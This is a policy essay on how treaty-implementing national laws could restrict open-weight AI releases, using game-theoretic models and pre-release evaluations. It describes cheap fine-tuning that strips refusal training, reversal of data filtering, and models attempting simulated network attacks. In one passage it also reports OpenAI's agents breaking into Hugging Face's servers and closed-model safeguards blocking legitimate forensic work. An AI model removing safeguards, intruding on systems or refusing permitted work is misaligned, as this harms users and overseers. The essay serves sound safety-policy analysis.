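# How national laws implementing an AI treaty could treat the release of open-weight models

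## What open-weight release is, and what an implementing law does

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. Companies in the United States, China and Europe publish such models. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable ones, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8, are Chinese. If governments conclude a treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at the time, they will have to decide whether companies under their jurisdiction may keep releasing open-weight models. The treaty would leave much of that decision to national laws, which differ. These differences may matter much more for published models than for most goods, because people in every country can download a file that one country allows onto the internet.

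### Weights, release and derivative models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, often many billions of them. When a user types a question, the model's code combines the text with the weights in a long series of arithmetic operations to produce the answer. The developer sets the weights by running the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers, which takes a lot of computing. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone who has those files and the code can run the model without the training data or the developer's help. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that one model can have several sets of weights: those from the main training run, those from intermediate checkpoints, and those of later, adjusted versions. A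 law on "the weights" of a model therefore has to specify which sets it covers.

Open-weight is a looser term than open-source. In software, open source means public code under a licence that lets others change it and pass it on. Many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, so outsiders can use the model but could not rebuild it. The European Union's AI Act has its own definition of free and open-source models, which depends on the licence as well as the weights. For controlling dangerous uses, the weights matter most, because users need them to adapt a model to a new purpose. Licence terms do little to stop that. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

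Release means making weights available to the public. Usually the developer uploads the files to a host, a service that stores weights and offers them for download. The best-known host is Hugging Face, which in mid-2025 held more than 200,000 text-generation models. A developer can also release weights without a host, as the French company Mistral did when it put out its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Some developers may stop short of release by giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or by widening access in stages and checking for problems between stages.

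The alternative is to keep the weights on the provider's own servers. The user then reaches the model through a website or an API (application programming interface, a connection that lets other programs send requests) and sees only the inputs and outputs. The two arrangements can look identical to the user, but a provider can place filters around a model on its servers, and a downloaded copy runs without them. The Chinese company DeepSeek accounts for this difference in a release policy of 3 December 2026. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's site or API does not include approval to publish the weights, and that the company plans to test candidates for download with the service's protections switched off.

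Someone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, such as text in a language that the original handled badly. It typically takes much less skill and computing than training from scratch. Other methods need no new data. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, pruning removes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. Any of these methods produces a derivative model, which its maker can also publish. Security-BERT, a tool for detecting cyber threats without exposing private data, is a fine-tuned version of an open model. A copy trained to drop the refusals that the developer put in is also a derivative model.

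### What the developer gives up

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, correct a fault for every user at once, and monitor use and close the accounts of people who misuse it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic closed the accounts of users who misused its Claude models, after finding uses that could have supported biological weapons development. A developer that has released a model's weights can do none of this for copies already downloaded. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it.

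Having a host delete the files does not help much either. NTIA notes that people who have already downloaded the weights can share them by other means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls releases irreversible without qualification. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Google, Nvidia and many other companies also signed, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that prohibition is the wrong response.

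Control over closed models is imperfect, since users find prompts that get around the safeguards and intruders can breach the servers. Nor does a released model escape the law entirely. Large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so a takedown request or an order to a cloud company can have some effect. Small models can run on a personal device. Among the ten text generators that users downloaded most from Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. Rules on use might reach the biggest models for a while, but would probably miss most copies of the small ones.

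A restriction works best on models that have not yet been released, but NTIA warned that the evidence to justify one might appear only after somebody has built or released a model with the dangerous capability. A release rule therefore has to be based on a forecast of what people will do with a model, and there is little chance of correcting the decision afterwards.

### Benefits and risks

Supporters of release point first to research. Academics and non-profit groups without a model of their own can examine a published one from the inside, for instance to study how it arrives at its outputs or where its safeguards fail. Supporters also expect lower prices. Any company with servers can offer the same public weights, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. A hospital or a bank can run the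 model on its own machines and keep its data to itself. A customer with its own copy also does not depend on one supplier. This helped Hugging Face in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. According to CBS News, the safeguards on advanced closed models blocked the company's forensic work as if it were an attack, and the company used open-weight models to help investigate. The evidence for economic gains is weaker than the enthusiasm for them suggests. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models themselves and had to infer the gains from the record of open-source software and open science.

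The most debated risk is misuse without safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a person with the weights can remove that training cheaply and without being observed. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named cyberattacks and biological attacks as his concerns. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote the same month that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In research cited by Özcan and colleagues, even well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by ordinary fine-tuning, and standard evaluations often failed to flag the damage. Faults in the original model can also spread quickly, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as a danger alongside misuse.

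The size of the risk depends on what it is compared with. NTIA counted only marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what is already possible with closed models, previously published models, and other technologies such as search engines. In July 2024 it concluded that the evidence could not settle whether restrictions were warranted, and could not rule them out for the future. Marginal risk still seems the right measure, but NTIA's conclusion is a poor guide to current models. AISI counts two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has observed since it began testing.

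People also disagree about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The signatories of the industry letter hold that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei doubts that this applies to biology, where an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly weaponise a virus, while the defence takes years even in the best case. He would use testing before release to decide the matter. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and several of the signatories sell the chips and servers that open ones run on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows that some models might enable acute misuse if open, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if closed. If that is right, a single rule for all open-weight models will be wrong for some of them.

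### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds states. A company that trains models is not a party to it, and generally commits no offence by doing what the treaty forbids unless national law also forbids it. An implementing law is the statute or regulation that turns a state's treaty duties into duties for the people and companies under its jurisdiction.

In the United States, the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention turned duties between states into legal duties for people and firms. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993, and the United States enacted the law in October 1998. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* defines a "person" as any individual, corporation, partnership, public or private institution or other entity located in the United States, and counts American ships and aircraft as part of the country's territory. It makes the State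 Department the National Authority, the office that deals with the treaty's international organisation. Title II of the Act, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, adds a chapter on chemical weapons to the federal criminal code. Anyone who develops, makes, stockpiles, transfers or uses such a weapon faces criminal and civil penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The government can also require private firms, such as chemical manufacturers, to file declarations and admit inspectors, and an executive order directed the Commerce Department to write the detailed rules, according to the department's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*.

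The Act would be hard to apply to model weights. It defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical falls outside the definition if its holder intends it for industry, medicine, research or another permitted purpose, and if the type and quantity fit that purpose. A factory can therefore handle phosgene, which is on the Act's lists, without breaking the law. A developer that releases weights gives the same files to every downloader and cannot know what each one intends. The quantity test also has no useful meaning for a file that anyone can easily copy.

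The Act also shows how national laws implementing the same treaty can differ. Congress included a national security exception to inspections. The Congressional Research Service reported that supporters of the Convention believed that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the treaty, and that the treaty would be weakened if other countries copied the provision. Harmonisation means bringing different countries' laws into line on points like this one.

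No treaty on frontier AI with implementing laws of this kind exists. Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in mid-2025 and found no international consensus on open-weight models and no common standard for deciding when to release one. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a declaration with 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. Evidence about what such laws could do must therefore come from existing and draft national laws, older treaties and export controls, and proposed texts for an AI treaty. This evidence is indirect because legislatures did not write the existing AI laws to carry out a common duty, the older regimes mostly dealt with physical goods, and nobody has tried the proposals.

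### Three choices for the law

A legislature implementing such a treaty could let anyone publish weights and instead punish misuse of a model, such as a cyberattack. The industry letter leans toward this approach. In 2024, NTIA recommended a version in which the government would not restrict developers for the time being, but would collect evidence, including on how long open models take to match closed ones, and stay ready to restrict access later.

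The law could instead attach conditions to release, such as tests, documentation or notice to an authority. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Amodei opposes banning open weights as a category but wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He adds that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model or monitor every user would amount to a prohibition, because no open-weight release could comply.

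Alternatively, the law could prohibit release above a threshold and leave releases below it unregulated. The threshold could be based on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), parameter count or performance. China's draft export controls use all three, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Fixed thresholds become outdated as techniques improve. NTIA observed that newer models with fewer than 10 billion parameters can match older ones above that size, so a size limit would allow the release of increasingly capable models.

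A legislature that sets conditions on release or prohibits it must also decide whom to bind. If the law binds only the original developer, a host may keep serving files that the developer published in breach of the law, and someone else may release a fine-tuned version.

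## Theory: why one permitting country can undo the restrictions of the others

Suppose four countries forbid their developers to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a fifth allows it. The fifth is a permitting country, meaning that its law allows a release that others restrict. Once a developer there publishes the weights, people in all five countries can download them, and the four bans do not keep the capability from anyone who wants it. The bans may still burden companies in the four countries, which have given up publishing such models. Banning the use of these models as well would mostly restrict people who never meant any harm.

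The argument rests on four premises:

- Weights copy across borders at almost no cost.
- Nobody can reverse a release.
- The released model matches the restricted ones in the dangerous capability.
- The people who would misuse the model are able to run it.

If all four premises are true, the other countries' laws do not change what a malicious user can obtain. Each premise is open to some doubt, and how much of the conclusion still holds depends on which one is false.

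### When a premise fails

The premise about copying is the most secure. One successful download of a model's weights can supply any number of users, whereas smugglers have to move every computer chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a chip-smuggling case as evidence that controls leak. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips. But controls on chips can miss some shipments and still reduce the number of chips that arrive. If weights worked like chips, the four restrictive laws would keep much of their value.

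If a release could be undone, a mistaken one would do harm only until the permitting country reversed its decision, and other governments could press it to do so. Takedown orders against the largest models come closest to undoing a release, but even if they removed every copy, users would keep what they had already learned from the model.

The premise about matching capability is probably the one most often false at any given moment. The permitting country's best model may be months behind the restricted ones, in which case the restrictions delay public access to the more advanced capabilities until that country's developers catch up. The comparison has to be of dangerous capabilities rather than whole models, since a model that is mediocre at most tasks could still be good at finding flaws in software. Once a public model is good enough for a particular attack, keeping a better one closed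 does little to prevent that attack.

Supervising cloud companies would still limit misuse of released models that are too large for personal machines. But hardware tends to become less of an obstacle over time. Gomes points to programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on consumer hardware, and cites a Stanford report that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. An attacker also needs more than a model. Making a pathogen, for example, still requires materials and laboratory skill, and controls on those work whatever the permitting country does.

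### Restraint as a weakest-link good

Restraint in releasing open-weight models is a public good, because a country benefits from it whether or not it contributes. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett points out that no world government can supply such goods or enforce an agreement to supply them. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by staying in than by leaving.

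The difficulty depends on how the contributions combine. Often they add up, so if five countries cut their emissions by the same amount and one of them stops, the world keeps four-fifths of the benefit. For a weakest-link good, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives the formula X = min(x_i), where x_i is what member i contributes and X is the amount available to everyone. A dyke around an island, for example, protects people only up to the height of its lowest stretch. If x_i is the strictness of country i's release rule, protection against a dangerous open-weight model follows the same formula as long as the four premises hold.

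A gap in one country's law would do less damage to other duties in an AI treaty, such as a duty on developers to report serious incidents to a national authority. If one of five similar countries left this duty out of its law, roughly a fifth of the reports would be lost, but the rest would still be useful. The harm would fall mainly on people in that country, whose regulator would learn of faults late, although the other countries would miss some warnings too. A treaty can therefore leave incident reporting largely to national preference with only modest harm, while a gap in the release rule could remove nearly all of the protection.

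Disease eradication is a well-known weakest-link problem between countries, because a virus that survives in one country can return to the rest. According to the task force's preface, the eradication of smallpox may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's civil war, in which the World Health Organization had no authority to intervene. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, note that two of the three types of wild poliovirus are gone, and attribute the long struggle with the third mainly to the weakest-link problem. Preventing release is in one respect harder than eradicating smallpox, because a ban has to hold for as long as the capability remains dangerous, whereas eradication has to succeed only once.

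Caparrós and Finus also work out how governments would behave. A country's payoff is B_i(Q) − C_i(q_i), where the benefit depends on Q, the lowest effort any country makes, and the cost depends on q_i, the country's own effort. Effort above the minimum brings no benefit, so each country matches the lowest effort among the others, up to the level that suits it best. If the countries are identical, high effort by all of them is stable, but so is no effort by any.

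In laboratory versions of this game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and players tend to end up near 1. Everyone earns 130 if the whole group picks 7, but a player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 earns only 10. Picking 1 guarantees 70. The average choice fell below 2 as the rounds went on. Caparrós and Finus explain this by the fear of other people's mistakes, since one mistake by anyone can ruin the return on a high number.

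Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, got a more encouraging result: less free riding for weakest-link goods than for other kinds. Their players moved in sequence, and someone who can see that others have already contributed has less reason to fear that their own contribution will be wasted. If that explains the difference, governments would be more willing to restrict release when they can check what the others have done. Formal agreements also helped in an experiment described by Caparrós and Finus, in which players could form teams that had to play the lowest number any member proposed. Players almost always formed teams, and the minimum typically rose to between 4 and 7.

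Those experiments used identical players, but countries want different things from open models. Gomes argues that for countries without the hardware to train large models, published weights are one of the most viable ways to gain AI capacity of their own. Such a country could lose a lot from a ban. In the weakest-link model, the least willing country sets the level for everyone, and Caparrós and Finus (2020) conclude in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* that coordination between unequal countries fails without transfers. Suppose a ban benefits one country by 10 and harms another by 3. The first can pay the second 4, and both come out ahead. If the ban harms the second country by 12, the first will not pay enough to persuade it. Instead of cash, the first country could offer cheap access to closed models or to the computing power to run permitted ones.

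### The unilateralist's curse

A country with good intentions can also permit a harmful release because its officials misjudge the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take some step alone. All the members want the common good and differ only in how well they think the step would serve it. The step goes ahead if the most optimistic member favours it. The highest of several estimates is usually too high, and the error tends to be larger in a larger group, so harmful steps happen too often. In one of their examples, the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, as many other people could have done, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

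In the mathematical version, a step has a true value V, which is negative if the step does harm. Each of N agents observes V plus a random error and acts if the result is above zero. If p is the chance that a single agent wrongly gets a positive result, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

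One remedy is for each agent to require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each agent should require an estimate above 0.54 when there are two agents and above 1 when there are four. This works only if the agents know roughly how many others could act and trust them to be equally careful.

Another remedy is to defer to the law. Bostrom and colleagues warn that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws only recreates the same situation among nations, because the nation with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to allow it. Leaving a release rule to national implementing laws has this problem. A strict law in one country can restrain an overconfident developer there, but it can't stop an overconfident government elsewhere from allowing the release.

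Deciding by majority vote works much better. Under the same assumptions, a majority of five countries would wrongly approve the harmful step only about 3% of the time. This assumes that countries make independent errors and obey the result. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a nation that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome, and see reasons to exclude it. But excluding it from the vote would not stop it from publishing a model.

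Requiring unanimous consent would create the opposite problem. If all five countries had to approve each release, a beneficial release with a true value of +1 would fail to win approval 58% of the time, because a single pessimistic country could block it. A treaty body that approves releases should therefore probably not give every member a veto.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their case for conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong, and many valued advances began with people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong habits of deference may have held back too many initiatives in the past, so that the curse partly corrected for them. *The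 Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, emphasizes their admission about history. The objection seems strong against a general duty to conform, but it is weaker against a rule that covers only models with a demonstrated dangerous capability, since nobody can undo a mistaken release.

The unilateralist's curse describes the decision to release a model better than the weakest-link game does, because release is a single act and whoever judges it most favourably, among those able to perform it, decides for everyone. The weakest-link game is more useful for designing the laws, because strictness comes in degrees and governments can bargain over it. Both leave out commercial rivalry. In the weakest-link game, a country that makes less effort than the others spares itself that effort but takes nothing from them. In practice, a permitting country could gain customers and influence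 because the others had stopped publishing models. It might then permit releases even if it agreed with the others about the danger and would have preferred a ban that bound everyone.

### The odds with five countries

The formula for the curse also applies when countries permit releases for reasons other than error. If each of n countries independently permits the release of a given model with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With five countries and p = 0.2, it is 67%. A treaty reduces n if it binds some of the countries and they obey it.

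| Countries bound | Independent decisions | Partly shared judgement | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 1 | 59% | 44% | 20% |
| 2 | 49% | 39% | 20% |
| 3 | 36% | 32% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the column for independent decisions, binding the first country lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, and binding the last lowers it by 20. Binding a country makes a difference only if no other country would have permitted the release anyway, which becomes more likely as fewer countries remain unbound. A treaty that binds four of the five countries therefore achieves only 70% of the possible reduction.

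Countries' decisions are correlated because their officials read the same test results and watch one another. The third column assumes a 50% chance that a model looks too dangerous for any country to permit, and otherwise a 40% chance that each country permits it, so the average for each country is still 20%. The total risk is lower than with independent decisions, but 20 of the 46 percentage points now remain until the last country is bound. If all five countries always made the same decision, binding only the first four would not reduce the risk.

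One country's decision can also make the opposite decision more likely elsewhere. If the one country left unbound sees a business opportunity in the others' restraint, its probability might rise from 20% to 50%, and binding the other four would lower the risk from 67% only to 50%. A treaty might instead make release less respectable, even in countries that stay outside it. There is no good basis for putting a number on either effect.

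A treaty's effect also depends on which countries it binds. If one country has a 60% chance of permitting the release and four others have a 10% chance each, the risk that at least one permits it is 74%. Binding all four cautious countries lowers that risk to 60%, while binding only the permissive one lowers it to 34%. The countries most willing to sign may be the cautious ones, whose participation reduces the risk least.

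The count should include only countries with a developer able to train such a model. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of large groups of AI chips) and China about 15%, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Gomes. If only those two countries had a capable developer, and each permitted the release with a probability of 20%, the risk would be 36%, and binding one of them would reduce it to 20%. Agreement is more feasible among a small number of countries, but the number may grow, because training a model of a given capability tends to get cheaper and a developer could move to a country that permits release. Even if the number stays the same, the risk grows over time. A single unbound country with a 20% chance of permitting the release each year, independently of earlier years, has a 67% chance of doing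 so within five years.

### What a restriction can delay

The probability model estimates the chance that a dangerous model gets out at all. If some country will eventually permit its release, it is more useful to measure how long the restrictions delay it. Suppose developers in the restricting countries would publish a capability today, and the nearest permitting country needs L months to match it. The restriction then delays publication by L months. If the developers would have kept the model closed for commercial reasons anyway, the restriction adds no delay. The delay can recur with each new capability, keeping published models L months behind, but only while the permitting country remains that far behind.

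Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate two such lags in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of more capable AI. If the United States paused alone, they expect that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but there was no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. On these figures, including China adds about eighteen months.

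Both estimates are for a halt to development, so the delay under a ban on release could be longer or shorter. A company that catches up may keep its model closed, which would lengthen the delay. But developers in the restricting countries would still improve their closed models and sell access to them, and competitors could train on those models' answers, which could shorten it. The measured lag between closed and open models is more direct evidence, though it reflects company strategy as well as ability.

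Suppose a Chinese developer could match an American model in six months, and there is a 50% chance that China would let it release the weights. If China does not, a developer in a third country publishes an equivalent after 24 months. An American ban alone would then delay the open release of a model this capable by 15 months on average, while a treaty that also bound China would delay it by 24.

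The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Software companies can use six months to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. A short delay would be worth less in biology, where Amodei says defences take years. A government that restricts release but spends nothing on such defences has mostly postponed the problem.

### Does restriction move the risk elsewhere?

Gomes objects that restricting access may make AI less safe. He argues that people who lose access to open models will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services, or providers outside Western regulation, where oversight is weaker. Besides the smuggled chips, he cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. He adds that attackers can weaken closed models too. In a 2024 experiment, Qi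 and colleagues compromised the safety training of a model that OpenAI offered for fine-tuning through its API, using only ten training examples and spending less than $0.20.

None of this evidence comes from a ban on release. The smuggled chips already existed, and the employees were using services open to the public. If no developer anywhere has published a model's weights, people can share them through informal channels only if someone steals them. Displacement on the scale that Gomes fears therefore requires a country that permits release or a model that is already public. Gomes also doubts that a single jurisdiction could contain models that are so easy to copy. On this point, his objection supports a common rule more than it supports free release.

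The claim about visibility is also doubtful. Already, no one can supervise a downloaded model on a private computer, as Gomes acknowledges when he describes local use. The experiment with OpenAI's model shows that keeping weights closed is not enough by itself, but a provider that sells fine-tuning can still inspect the training data and refuse the job.

Gomes is more persuasive about people with legitimate needs. A hospital that loses access to new open models may send its data to a foreign provider or keep using an old model with known faults. He expects less displacement where a government combines restriction with monitored cloud services and subsidised access. These services and subsidies would cost money, but funding them could also persuade a reluctant country to join the treaty.

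His preferred solution is to allow wide release and build checks into the chips that run the models. He concedes that older chips without such checks would stay in use for years. During that time, a model published under his scheme could run on them unchecked.

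## Experiments: what tests before release can and cannot establish

A government that wants neither a ban nor unrestricted release could require each model to pass a test before its developer publishes the weights. Anyone with the weights can remove safeguards that the developer added after training, so the test would have to predict how dangerous the model will be once other people can change it. OpenAI tried to deal with this problem in 2025, before it released its open-weight language model gpt-oss.

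### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker by training gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, and then to do as well as possible in biology and in breaking into computers. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. They compared the modified model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

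OpenAI wanted to know whether the modified model would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The researchers assessed this indirectly, by comparing the model with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, on question sets about subjects such as mistakes in laboratory protocols. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the others. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model.

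In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The researchers used 264 hacking puzzles for training and kept the hardest ones for the final test, where the modified model scored below o3. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly or gave up on promising approaches. Better general-purpose agents might therefore be better attackers, even without training in hacking.

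According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The modified model may have been only slightly below High in biology, since OpenAI had begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as High the month before.

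In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured against a changing baseline and without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Wallace and colleagues themselves acknowledge part of the problem, warning that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to a High level.

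If national laws under a treaty judged new models by comparing them with published ones, one country's decision to permit a release would affect what the others allow. Once a developer in that country had released a dangerous model, an equivalent model from anywhere else would pass because it would add little risk. The comparison fairly describes the effect of the second release, but a law that relied on it alone would become weaker with each release, so the law would also need a fixed limit on capability.

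### Filtering the training data

A regulator could have more confidence in a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can produce such a model by filtering the training data. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might relate to biological weapons. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In another, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training required.

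The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general subjects. They did much worse on WMDP-Bio, which asks about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, and they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. When the researchers trained the models further on the kind of text they had removed, the effect of filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards tested for comparison.

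The experiment used small models that were weaker than others of their size, and it tested factual knowledge in only one field. A filtered model could still answer a question when given a passage containing the answer, so a search tool might restore much of what filtering removes. No combination of defences tested withstood an attack that both trained the model further and gave it such a passage. Filtering also seems better at removing knowledge of facts than at preventing tendencies, such as a readiness to produce toxic text.

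O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and suggest that an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good training text. The WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering costs less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has the text.

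Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, also ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as other language models learn patterns in text. Developers typically publish the weights of these models. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predictions about viral proteins and stayed about as good at the rest, and the difference grew with the size of the model. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so a lack of data would do little to prevent this. The cost rose with model size, and filtering may hold up better in much larger models.

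A developer can also work against unwanted knowledge during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, and at regular intervals trained the model to become worse at predicting some of it. A model with about 1 billion parameters then needed 2.1 million tokens of further training to catch up with an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.1 million it needed after filtering alone. In a model about a ninth of that size, the factor was three. The obstacle is still small in absolute terms, since 2.1 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text in the larger model's original training.

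A statute that only required developers to filter their data could achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. A better law would specify a result, such as the amount of further training that a model must withstand, and require somebody to test it.

### Evaluations by government institutes

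In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks that it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek reported results level with those of American models only two months old. A developer that chooses its own tests can make a model look stronger, and DeepSeek had commercial reasons to do so. A law that restricts capable models would instead give the developer a reason to make the same model look weaker.

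In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre judged that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. The gap between it and the closed American models depends heavily on the task:

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
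| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| Building attacks on a known software flaw (ExploitBench) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |

The four models score nearly the same on science questions, but Mythos Preview scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on building attacks. A law that set its limit by a general science test would therefore barely distinguish models that differ widely in what an attacker could do with them.

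In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. CAISI did not test any version with the built-in safeguards removed, but refusals can't have lowered the score on building attacks much. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, CAISI also did not train the model further, and specialised training might have raised that score. CAISI published the assessment three weeks after the release, too late to influence it.

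CAISI and AISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model, starting with some access to a deliberately vulnerable corporate network, completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but far worse than the leading American models, and its safeguards did not block these tasks.

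One success in ten attempts is a weak basis for a legal decision. The true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, with 95% confidence. If it is 10%, and the law allows release only when a model fails all ten attempts, the model would still pass 35% of the time. If the developer could submit three slightly different versions, or submit one model to regulators in three countries, the chance of at least one pass would rise to 72%. An attacker can also keep trying, and at 10% per attempt would have a 90% chance of at least one success within 22 attempts.

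### How much a model helps a novice

Test scores are only indirect evidence of how much a model helps a person. Researchers can measure that help by comparing how people do the work with and without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Participants attempted a series of tasks representing part of the work of producing a virus. The core series was completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

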